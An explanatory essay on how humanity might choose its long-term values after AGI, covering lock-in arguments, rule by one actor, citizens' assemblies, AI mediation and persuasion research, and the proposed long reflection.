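# Procedures for choosing humanity's long-term values after AGI: deliberation, bargaining and their alternatives

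## What is being chosen and how the choice could go wrong

A civilisation's long-term values are the aims that govern how it uses its resources over very long periods. No society has had to settle them for good, because laws get repealed, empires fall, and each generation gives way to people who want different things. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could end this turnover. Whoever controlled such systems might fix a set of aims and have machines carry them out for millions of years. Someone would then have to choose those aims, and the method would matter about as much as the result. Proposed methods include citizens' assemblies, bargaining among rival moral theories, and leaving the choice to markets and elections.

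*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) collects many of the questions that a choice of long-term values would have to answer, including how many beings there should be. Suppose a fixed stock of resources can support either 10 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 90 each, or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is better, by 1,000 billion units to 900 billion. A critical-level view counts only each person's wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. If the threshold is 2, the smaller population is better, by 880 billion to minus 1,000 billion.

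Another question is what makes a life good. Hedonists judge a life by its pleasant and unpleasant experiences, preference theorists by whether people get what they want, and objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge and friendship. The three camps can mostly agree on policy today because health, money and education improve lives on all three views. That agreement weakens once engineers can design minds. A galaxy of permanently blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody would be close to ideal for a hedonist, but many objective-list theorists would consider it nearly worthless. If those minds are digital, somebody must also decide whether people may own them or whether they get to vote, in which case they would soon outvote everyone else.

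Humanity would also have to choose what to do with the resources of other star systems. The first to arrive could keep them, everyone alive could get an equal share, or humanity could leave most of the cosmos alone as a nature reserve. Each option would look catastrophic to some people. Questions like these could also be settled without anyone deliberately deciding them. If settlers take whatever they reach, the first to arrive will get the resources by default.

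### Whether the choice could become permanent

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty. The most detailed argument that AGI makes lock-in feasible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-in* defines the term by how uncertain the future is. A feature of the future locks in at some moment if its long-run course was open before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. This definition includes cases where rulers could change course at any time but never will.

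The argument begins with how to preserve what a constitution's drafters meant. The written text records little of what they thought, so later judges have to guess how they would have ruled on a new case. An AGI that had discussed thousands of edge cases with the drafters could answer directly, as could a digital emulation of a drafter's brain. Ordinary engineering can keep the data that makes up either one intact. If a system stores many copies of the data and uses the majority reading, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Spreading the copies across the planet protects against losing them all to a fire or earthquake.

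The institution also needs staff who will keep pursuing what the record prescribes. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AGI systems might not if developers solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that nobody has solved it, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution that had already shut down rival AI could accept slow and wasteful testing. The systems might still drift as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could keep an untouched copy of the original AI and start it afresh for each hard case. It could present the arguments to several such copies in different orders and compare their verdicts. It could also forbid philosophical inquiry altogether if it feared drift enough.

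Finally, somebody might try to overthrow the institution. Here the three assume what they call a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AI agents as it likes, and is driven to keep its position. It could use a small fraction of its output to have AI watch every human being. It could suppress revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting, so it need not be a tyranny.

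They regard the storage and defence steps as solid and the alignment and drift steps as less certain, because they cannot exclude every source of change. They are most confident that stability is feasible for millions of years on Earth, where a society could simply stagnate. For a trillion years, they put the probability at 20% or more. They concede that if all institutions willing to do serious philosophy ended up with the same values, only institutions that refused to do it could lock in different ones. Their argument concerns what somebody could build and gives little evidence about whether anybody would build it.

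Goldstein and Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that no entity in history has been a dominant institution in the sense that lock-in requires. The main question about lock-in is therefore how such an institution could arise, which is a political question. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from gaining that kind of dominance. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to permanent consolidation of power, and they doubt that many independent powers would agree to it. Groups that want a binding compromise already have contracts and legislation, and may not want one that lasts forever.

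The absence of a world government so far is weaker evidence than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that a world government has not been technologically possible for very long, so its absence "doesn't tell us that much", and that the armies of past empires could always defect. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how one country could also come to dominate without the others' consent. While all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. If AGI makes growth speed up over time, a country slightly ahead pulls further ahead, and could end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone, though only if it tried hard to.

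William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in does not require a single hegemon. A country could lock in its own regime and keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their military AI to enforce it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start may hold them indefinitely. Lock-in also doesn't require the full technology at the start, because a government secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Goldstein and Salib still have a point, because each of these routes depends on decisions that institutions could block. Lock-in therefore depends on politics, but their reply doesn't show that it is improbable.

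### Wants and judgements

A procedure for choosing values can try to give people what they want, or it can try to pool their best guesses about what is right. Markets and bargains do the first, while juries do the second, since jurors' preferences about the defendant are supposed to be irrelevant. Elections do some of each, and voters rarely say whether they are voting for what they want or for what they think is right.

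Counting what people want can lead to a different decision from counting what they judge to be right, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a hundred people must decide whether to allow the ownership of digital minds that were designed to enjoy serving. Seventy would profit and want it allowed. Thirty of those seventy nonetheless think ownership wrongs the minds, as do the thirty people who have nothing to gain. The group would allow ownership by 70 to 30 if it counted wants, but forbid it by 60 to 40 if it counted judgements.

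Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this gap with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in abundance, free and very happy, without war or environmental destruction. Everybody gets most of what they want for themselves. This future could still be a disaster by the standards of several serious moral views, for instance because it is tiny compared with what it could have been. The people living in it might not notice the loss, because those who missed out were never created.

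Pooling judgements can make a group more accurate than its members. If each of three people has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, and their errors are independent, the majority picks it about 65% of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is roughly 98%. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 people is almost always wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. On the simplest anti-realist view, where "better" just means "preferred by me", there is no right answer for the group to find, so asking people for their judgements only collects their preferences.

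Motives complicate the choice further. One donor wants to help the poor and would go on wanting to whatever she learned about ethics. Another wants to do whatever is best, believes that this means helping the poor, and would switch if someone convinced her otherwise. Philosophers say that the second donor wants the good *de dicto*, under that description. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that most people today resemble the first donor in that they want more of the things they like. If a procedure asks such people for their considered moral judgement, they may answer honestly without intending to act on their answer.

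### Four tests, and the case of a single ruler

Every procedure rests on some premise about people or about ethics, and the premise may be false. Four questions bring out what happens then:

1. What does the procedure produce if its main premise is false?
2. Can anyone correct the result later?
3. Who could capture the procedure, or coerce those who take part?
4. Who is left out?

The simplest procedure is for one person, or the leadership of one company, to decide. The ruler starts from their own values, reflects and takes AI advice as much as they like, and has AI systems carry out the decision. A company might get into this position by outgrowing the world economy, which Forethought considers less likely for a single firm than for a country but still "strikingly plausible".

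MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a very good future. This view depends on assuming that moral questions have answers, that a ruler with superintelligent advisers would look for and find them, and that the ruler would then act on them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people who worry most about extreme misuse of AI, such as a small group using it to build weapons, will accept more concentrated power to prevent it.

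If moral questions have no single answer, or the ruler does not care what it is, one person's tastes determine the future. The last assumption, that the ruler acts on what the advisers find, looks the weakest. Politicians tend to appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a ruler can do the same with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the assumption can fail whether or not moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. If believing that something is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it, a ruler who suspects that the truth would demand sacrifices has a reason not to find out. If belief and motive are separate, the ruler can learn the truth and ignore it.

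A dictatorship corrects its mistakes only if the ruler is willing. A dictator might reflect at length or hand back power, but never has to hear an opposing argument. Death has always removed dictators eventually, but MacAskill expects AGI to weaken that check through longer lives, digital copies of the ruler, or citizens designed from the start to approve of the regime. The contest for the position also creates a risk of capture. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to win it are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so it is a mistake to picture a kindly philosopher-king. Dictatorship also excludes everyone else, along with any bargain they might have struck. Liberals reject it for this reason whatever the ruler decides, because they believe no agent, however wise, has the right to impose its values on others.

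Goldstein and Salib use deliberately artificial numbers to consider whether a seizure of power by a small group with good morals could be worth the risk. In their example, the group would achieve 50% of the best possible value if it succeeded, but it has only a 20% chance of success. Preserving markets and democracy would yield 45% for certain. If failure counts as zero, the seizure has an expected value of 10% and would need a 90% chance of success to break even. If democracy yielded only 15%, a 30% chance would be enough. The case for the seizure therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks the ordinary alternative is. Counting failure as zero also favors the seizure, because a failed coup could do harm.

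### Two groups and one stock of resources

We can compare procedures using one small example. Group A has 70% of the people and group B has 30%. They must divide all the resources their civilisation will ever have. A gets a share *t*, between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest.

Utility measures how well an outcome serves a group's values, here on a scale from 0 (the group gets nothing) to 1 (it gets everything). A's utility is √*t*, so A has diminishing returns. The first 1% of resources raises A's utility from 0 to 0.1, while the last 1% adds only about 0.005. B's utility is 1 − *t*, so each additional 1% adds 0.01 to B's utility, however much B already has.

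| A's share *t* | A's utility √*t* | B's utility 1 − *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar real disagreement, in which most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in one galaxy, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as many flourishing lives as the universe can hold. That majority would be satisfied with far less than A, who under the square root still needs 81% of everything to reach 0.9. The example also assumes that neither group minds what the other does with its share, which would be false if A wanted the distant galaxies left untouched. The 0-to-1 scale is a convention, so 0.5 for A is not necessarily as good as 0.5 for B.

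A ruler serving only A would set *t* to 1, and a ruler serving only B would set it to 0. If A's ruler chose 0.81 instead, A would lose a tenth of its utility and B would gain almost a fifth of its maximum utility. The procedure determines whether *t* should be 0.81 or much lower, and whether A's larger numbers should count at all.

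## Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people picked by lot who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and recommend what to do. Ireland used one to review its abortion law, and France used one to plan cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. An assembly on long-term values could draft principles itself or advise another body on how to choose them. This would avoid leaving the choice to a single ruler without requiring everyone to study population ethics. Organisers ask members what would be right for everyone, so an assembly mostly collects judgements about that, although members can still vote in their own interest.

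### From the lottery to the vote

In November 2025 an assembly on AI met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to its final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Swiss statistical office had drawn at random from French-speaking Switzerland. The letter invited people to complete a survey, and 734 did. Of these, 177 (about 2.5% of those invited) were willing to attend all four days.

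People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from people who don't. Volunteers were more likely than survey respondents as a whole to have a tertiary education (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7% against 11%). To correct this, the organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political leaning, and ran a weighted lottery that favoured volunteers from underrepresented categories. In the final group of 40, 37.5% had a tertiary education and 8% were on the right. Weighting corrects only for traits the organisers measured, so if people who trust institutions are more likely to accept an invitation, the assembly will be more trusting than the public.

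Small groups also differ from the population by chance. In the two-group example, B has 30% of the people, so a random group of 40 contains 12 of them on average, but it could easily contain 7 or 17. A view that 1% of people hold is absent from a group of 40 about two times in three, and from a group of 100 more than one time in three. A world assembly of 100 would leave most countries without a member.

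On the first day in Lausanne, the members agreed on rules for discussion, such as balanced speaking time. A professor from the AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation with the assembly. On the second day, the members questioned more experts, then listed the issues they cared about most in small groups. By the end of the third day, they had narrowed eight clusters of issues to five and written objectives for each. On the last day, working groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voted when it had to choose, and edited the wording. The 20 resulting proposals include a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

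A lobby cannot bribe the members of a citizens' assembly before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. It would do better to influence the people who frame the question and choose the experts. In Lausanne, the organising institute supplied the main speaker. The members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. They may have learned something true about AI, or they may have picked up the speaker's outlook. An exit survey of the members alone can't distinguish the two.

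The last step is to link the assembly to a body with power. No authority has to adopt the Lausanne proposals. Other governments have promised their assemblies a formal reply, a vote in parliament or a referendum. An advisory assembly can do little lasting damage because a legislature can reject its advice or convene a new assembly, but the legislature can reject good advice just as easily.

### Whether a sample can speak for everyone

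The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion, where people exchange reasons and nobody relies on threats or rank. No real public meets those conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to approximate them for a small group. He surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced briefing material, has them discuss the question with a moderator, and surveys them again. The second survey estimates what the whole public would think if it had the time and information to consider the question.

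Fishkin accepts that choosing an assembly by lot sacrifices mass participation. He describes a "trilemma" between political equality, participation and careful deliberation, in which achieving any two tends to undermine the third. A national election gives everyone an equal vote, but most voters never study the issues. An open online forum can have many participants and serious discussion, but organised interests may dominate it. An assembly picked by lot gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but includes only a tiny share of the public.

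Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends choosing members by lottery because it brings together people who think differently. Similar experts tend to get stuck at the same point, while a more varied group has more ways of getting past it. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that bodies picked by lot could do much of the work of elected legislatures, because everyone has the same chance of serving. Condorcet's jury theorem would be a weaker defence, because it assumes that people make independent mistakes, and members who have spent four days talking to each other no longer do.

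Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a sample cannot authorise a decision for everyone else. The assembly resembles the public before it meets, but if the discussion works, its members change their minds and no longer resemble the public. Suppose 60% of a country opposes a measure and 60% of its assembly comes to support it. If the assembly decides, other citizens must obey people they did not choose and cannot remove, based on reasoning they did not take part in. Lafont calls this blind deference. She would use assemblies to start a public debate or to challenge a law, and leave the decision to the citizens.

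Landemore's side can reply that voters also defer to elected parliaments, since few follow the reasoning behind most laws. But voters can dismiss a parliament they regret electing. A more practical reply is to let the assembly recommend and the voters decide. That answers Lafont's objection within one country, but it returns the decision to people who have not deliberated. It works less well for a choice meant to last millions of years, because most of the people it affects do not exist yet and cannot vote. They also couldn't reverse the decision later, so they would have to defer to the assembly permanently.

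### What happened when assemblies met

The best controlled evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin and colleagues held in Dallas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questionnaires but did not attend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Supporters of each party also grew considerably warmer towards supporters of the other.

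News events cannot explain these changes, because the control group did not change in the same way. But the experiment compared attending the whole weekend with not attending, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the briefing, the conversations or meeting opponents over lunch. In a 2024 follow-up paper, Fishkin and colleagues reported that participants still differed from the control group in how they voted a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement.

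Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. After five weekends, 64% of its members voted in April 2017 that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and in May 2018 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the members had not drifted far from the public. They are weaker evidence that the assembly changed public opinion, because opinion was already moving and there was no control group. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, by 68% and 74%, although the government had altered the assembly's wording.

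President Macron made a stronger promise to the 150 members of the French climate convention, telling them he would pass their proposals on "without filter". They produced 149 proposals over nine months. He immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament then dropped or weakened many others. The members met again in February 2021 to grade how the government had treated their work, and gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

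The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis showed that organisers can recruit a rough sample of humanity. They used a lottery to pick 100 points on a world map, weighted towards densely populated areas. Local organisations near each point found candidates, and a second lottery chose one from each place. The 100 members met online with interpreters for about 68 hours and presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit, though no government had committed to acting on it.

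A European panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens discussed AI along with media literacy, inequality and other topics. It gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will "inform" the Commission's work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. No assembly on AI has had more formal power than this. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

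Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global assembly independent of both governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player settles for less if they doubt the others. Companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. That trust requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. An assembly might be a credible witness because no party appointed it, but its independence would also leave it with no power to enforce anything.

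### When discussion makes people more extreme

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has long documented cases in which deliberation goes wrong. In a 2005 experiment, he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, both in Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members' views also moved closer to those of the rest of their group, even in the opinions they gave anonymously afterwards.

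Sunstein calls this group polarisation and gives two main explanations. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments members hear support the same side. People also want the others' approval, so they shift towards the position the group seems to admire.

Another of Sunstein's experiments bears more directly on moral judgement. He, Schkade and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries to decide how severely to punish companies. When jurors used a rating scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they had to name a sum of money, the jury usually settled on more than its median member had wanted beforehand. The three concluded that arguments for a larger award are easier to make. If some ethical positions have the same rhetorical advantage, an assembly could drift towards them even with diverse members and a fair briefing.

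Fishkin's groups differed from the Colorado ones in several ways. Random sampling mixed people who disagreed, moderators made sure everyone spoke, and the briefing material gave both sides. Members could question rival experts, and they recorded their views in private questionnaires without having to reach a joint verdict. A Finnish experiment helps separate the effect of mixing people from the effects of the other features. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) had about 200 people discuss immigration, some in mixed groups and some with others who already agreed with them. All the groups had facilitators, ground rules and background information. The groups of immigration sceptics did not become more hostile and if anything became more tolerant. This structure therefore seems to prevent some polarisation even among people who already agree. Most citizens' assemblies, including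 the one in Lausanne, have to agree on a text, so they do not use private questionnaires as their final product.

On some long-term questions, an assembly cannot have a diverse membership. If an assembly were deciding whether people may own digital minds, every member would be a potential owner, and the minds themselves would have no seat. The assembly could include every nationality and religion and still lack the diversity that mattered for this question, as the Boulder groups did for theirs.

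### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and discussions become unmanageable when too many people take part. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind built to help with these problems. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, then shows the group the winners. The participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the top one. The system then drafts revised statements, and the group votes again.

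To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a large bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they did not get the round of criticism that improves the machine's statements. In separate groups, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also agreed more after using the machine, while groups whose members only exchanged opinions did not.

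A statement that everyone accepts can still misrepresent some of them. Outside judges thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human ones did, but saw no difference in how well the two covered the minority's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, notes that the machine gave minorities roughly proportional weight at first, and more than that after it had read the criticisms. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on summarising 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and found that every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else.

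A statement that 1,000 people endorse may be too bland to guide anyone, and no person can read 1,000 opinions to check whether the AI invented some. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters, so that participants could inspect every stage. People would still have to read, write and come back for each round, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this effort as the remaining bottleneck. Its remedy is to have AI representatives deliberate for them, but then people no longer hear each other's reasons.

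Face-to-face talk may also build relationships between members in a way that private exchanges with a machine don't. In Camden, in London, the think tank Demos ran online sessions with 41 randomly selected residents, partly without video. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, several residents would have preferred to see each other throughout, and starting with video was crucial for building relationships. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the political theorist Volpe, that a system that searches for the statement with the widest approval treats consensus as the goal of discussion, which Habermas did not. Using AI can also skew who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they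 were sceptical of AI. An AI-run assembly on the future role of AI would therefore tend to lose the members most likely to object to it.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes a method that keeps the disagreement visible by producing a short list of statements instead of one. If 100 people are allotted five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A language model looks for the statement that some block of 20 would most strongly endorse. The procedure adds it to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it best, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. This guarantees that if any 20 people would all endorse the same possible statement, at least one of them endorses a statement on the list. In the two-group example, if B's 30 members agree on a statement, the list cannot leave all of them out.

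The guarantee is a mathematical result that assumes the language model predicts people's opinions perfectly and always finds the best statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantee to models that are only approximately right. In a trial of the original method with 100 US residents, a large majority felt that a list of five statements represented them well. But the method has a narrower purpose than an assembly, because it describes a disagreement without settling it.

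### AI as a persuader

Assembly members need briefing, and AI will be the cheapest and most knowledgeable source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such a source could shift people's views. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants typed messages to either a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. In the first three, the topic was a British policy question, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had three weeks' notice. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24%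 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

As a rough illustration, suppose 30 members of a 40-person assembly oppose a proposal. If AI converted opponents at the rate in the experiment and nobody moved the other way, the assembly would pass the proposal by 24 to 16. With the most successful human persuaders, it would split about evenly.

AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human message length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants who read more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

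These systems were told to persuade, so the results show how persuasive a slanted briefing could be. An honest one might be much less so. The people who write the instructions would then be the obvious target for anyone trying to capture an assembly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building the models could also tilt contests by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. An assembly could limit how much its AI adviser writes and have humans check the claims. The limit would reduce the AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, which is still a lot of influence if only one side has it.

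Consulting several AI systems is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since systems with similar training may agree because they share a mistake. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people quickly became more confident on factual questions when most of the AI systems they consulted agreed. The effect on questions of value was smaller and less consistent.

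Delaying the vote helps more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An assembly that votes on its fourth day does so while the effect is near its peak. A second vote half a year later, with no further contact with the adviser, would remove most of the effect. Members would also forget some of what they had correctly learned, but a six-month delay matters very little for a choice that could last millions of years.

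### From policies to ultimate values

Events can show that a policy has failed, as when emissions stay high despite a climate plan, and the next government can then try something else. There is no such test for a decision about how many beings should exist, or whether a galaxy of blissful minds is worth creating. As in the common-sense utopia, the people living with a wrong choice might never notice.

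The methods for recruiting members and running discussions should carry over to questions about long-term values, since weighted lotteries and moderated tables work the same way whatever the topic. The changes of opinion seen in assemblies may not carry over, because they can come from learning facts without any change in aims. A voter may drop her support for mass deportation once she learns what it would cost, but a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on every fact about blissful minds and still disagree about their worth. Expert testimony has the same limit. Engineers can tell an assembly whether a power grid will cope, while moral philosophers can explain the arguments in population ethics but disagree about the conclusion. Whoever selects the philosophers therefore has some influence over the assembly's answer.

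Ireland's abortion assembly came closest to addressing a question about ends, because its members had to consider the moral status of a fetus. They showed that ordinary people can discuss such a question calmly and reach a clear majority. That majority is evidence of the right answer only if people are more often right than wrong about such questions, and there is no independent way to check whether they are.

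Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people form their values partly by deliberating together, and that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Even an AI that could predict an election's result with certainty could not replace the election, because the result's authority comes from people taking part. They have research priorities in mind, but the argument would apply at least as well to a civilisation's aims. If they are right, an assembly can't be mistaken in the way that a jury can, so its conclusions may not need checking. It also has no special claim to bind later assemblies, which would have the same authority to decide differently. Their view therefore supports holding assemblies repeatedly and counts against locking in any one result.

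How members came to change their minds also matters. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) distinguishes changes of value that a person would endorse on reflection from changes due to pressure or manipulation. Organisers could interview members some months after the sessions and ask them to defend their new view to somebody who rejects it. This would identify people who had merely gone along with the others at their table. It might miss people whose adviser had manipulated them skilfully, since they could sincerely endorse the change.

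In the two-group example, discussion could help with the division of resources by making members from A notice how little they would gain from the last fifth. But an assembly has no formula that turns what its members learn into a value of *t*, so the voting rule may decide the division. If a group of 40 has 28 members from A and 12 from B, a simple majority lets A take everything. If a proposal needs 30 votes, A must win over at least two members of B, and the discussion starts to resemble a negotiation because B can ask for something in return.

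Organisers could also test how much an assembly's conclusions depend on who takes part by running twenty assemblies on the same question in different countries, with different experts and AI advisers. If all twenty reached similar conclusions, chance and local pressure would be unlikely explanations, though the comparison would not reveal an error that all humans share. If they disagreed, combining their answers would require another procedure.

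## Postponing the choice for a long period of reflection

A civilisation that is unsure of its values could put off choosing them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then take time to work out what is valuable, and then act on the answer. Ord and MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection. MacAskill argues for it by pointing to past moral mistakes. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill concludes that people today have probably made errors just as bad and should look for them before spreading across the galaxy.

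Ord's book suggests reflecting for centuries or more, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) suggests "many centuries". In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion he mentioned a million years.

On a cosmic scale, humanity seems to lose little by waiting. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of its future. He gave that figure in a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, where he also said that the reflection should ideally last thousands of years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses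 that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, 10,000 years would lose a thousandth of 1%, so even a tiny improvement in the final choice would outweigh the loss. These estimates leave out the people who would live and die during the wait.

### The stages and who would enforce them

Ord calls the safety that must come first existential security, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It has to stay low because, as *What is existential security* points out, even a small constant risk eventually makes disaster almost certain. A yearly risk of one in a thousand leaves a 90% chance of getting through a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 years. Governments would have to keep nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI under control in every country.

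Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Setting up either would be the sort of decision that people were supposed to reflect on first. In his exchange with Dai, Ord grants that a strict order of stages is a simplification, but he still thinks it makes sense to deal with current dangers before reflecting. How much this helps depends on how much safety humanity can get from measures it could later undo, such as arms treaties, because a world government with the only nuclear arsenal may never give it up.

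Someone must also prevent irreversible steps while people reflect. Ord would delay both the settlement of the galaxy and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in all fields. The enforcer would need to inspect data centres and launch sites everywhere, because a single expedition that evaded the ban might claim star systems permanently. Stocker describes how the ban could collapse. A group that values being first to the stars more than a better-considered future has a reason to leave early, and others who expect it to leave have less reason to wait. Even a weak temptation could end the ban. If 20 states were able to break it, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance that all of them would keep it for 1,000 years would be about 14%.

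Enforcing the postponement might not require a worldwide police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can stifle a single field while the rest of society carries on as before. That is plausible for decades, but over a thousand years regulators would have to succeed every year, even if cheaper computing let small groups do what only states and large companies can do now.

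MacAskill wants the reflection to be varied and fairly free. Different societies would try different ways of living, and migration between them would give some evidence of which were better. Rules would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by officials, and might stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the others. Some international body would therefore have to enforce limits on propaganda and population. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, observes that population limits would spoil the evidence from migration, because the most attractive countries would fill up and close their borders. Ord would rather have no formal structure, since a badly designed one could trap people in a mistake. He expects philosophy, politics, religion and civil society to continue the moral progress of the past three thousand years.

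Dai doubts that time is the main thing people lack. Flattery and plausible but bad arguments mislead them, they use moral opinions to compete for status, and they overrate their own grasp of philosophy. Dai thinks humanity could not be secure until it had largely corrected these faults, because shared overconfidence might lead it to end the reflection early. Ord puts security first, but regards the two proposals as parts of one project.

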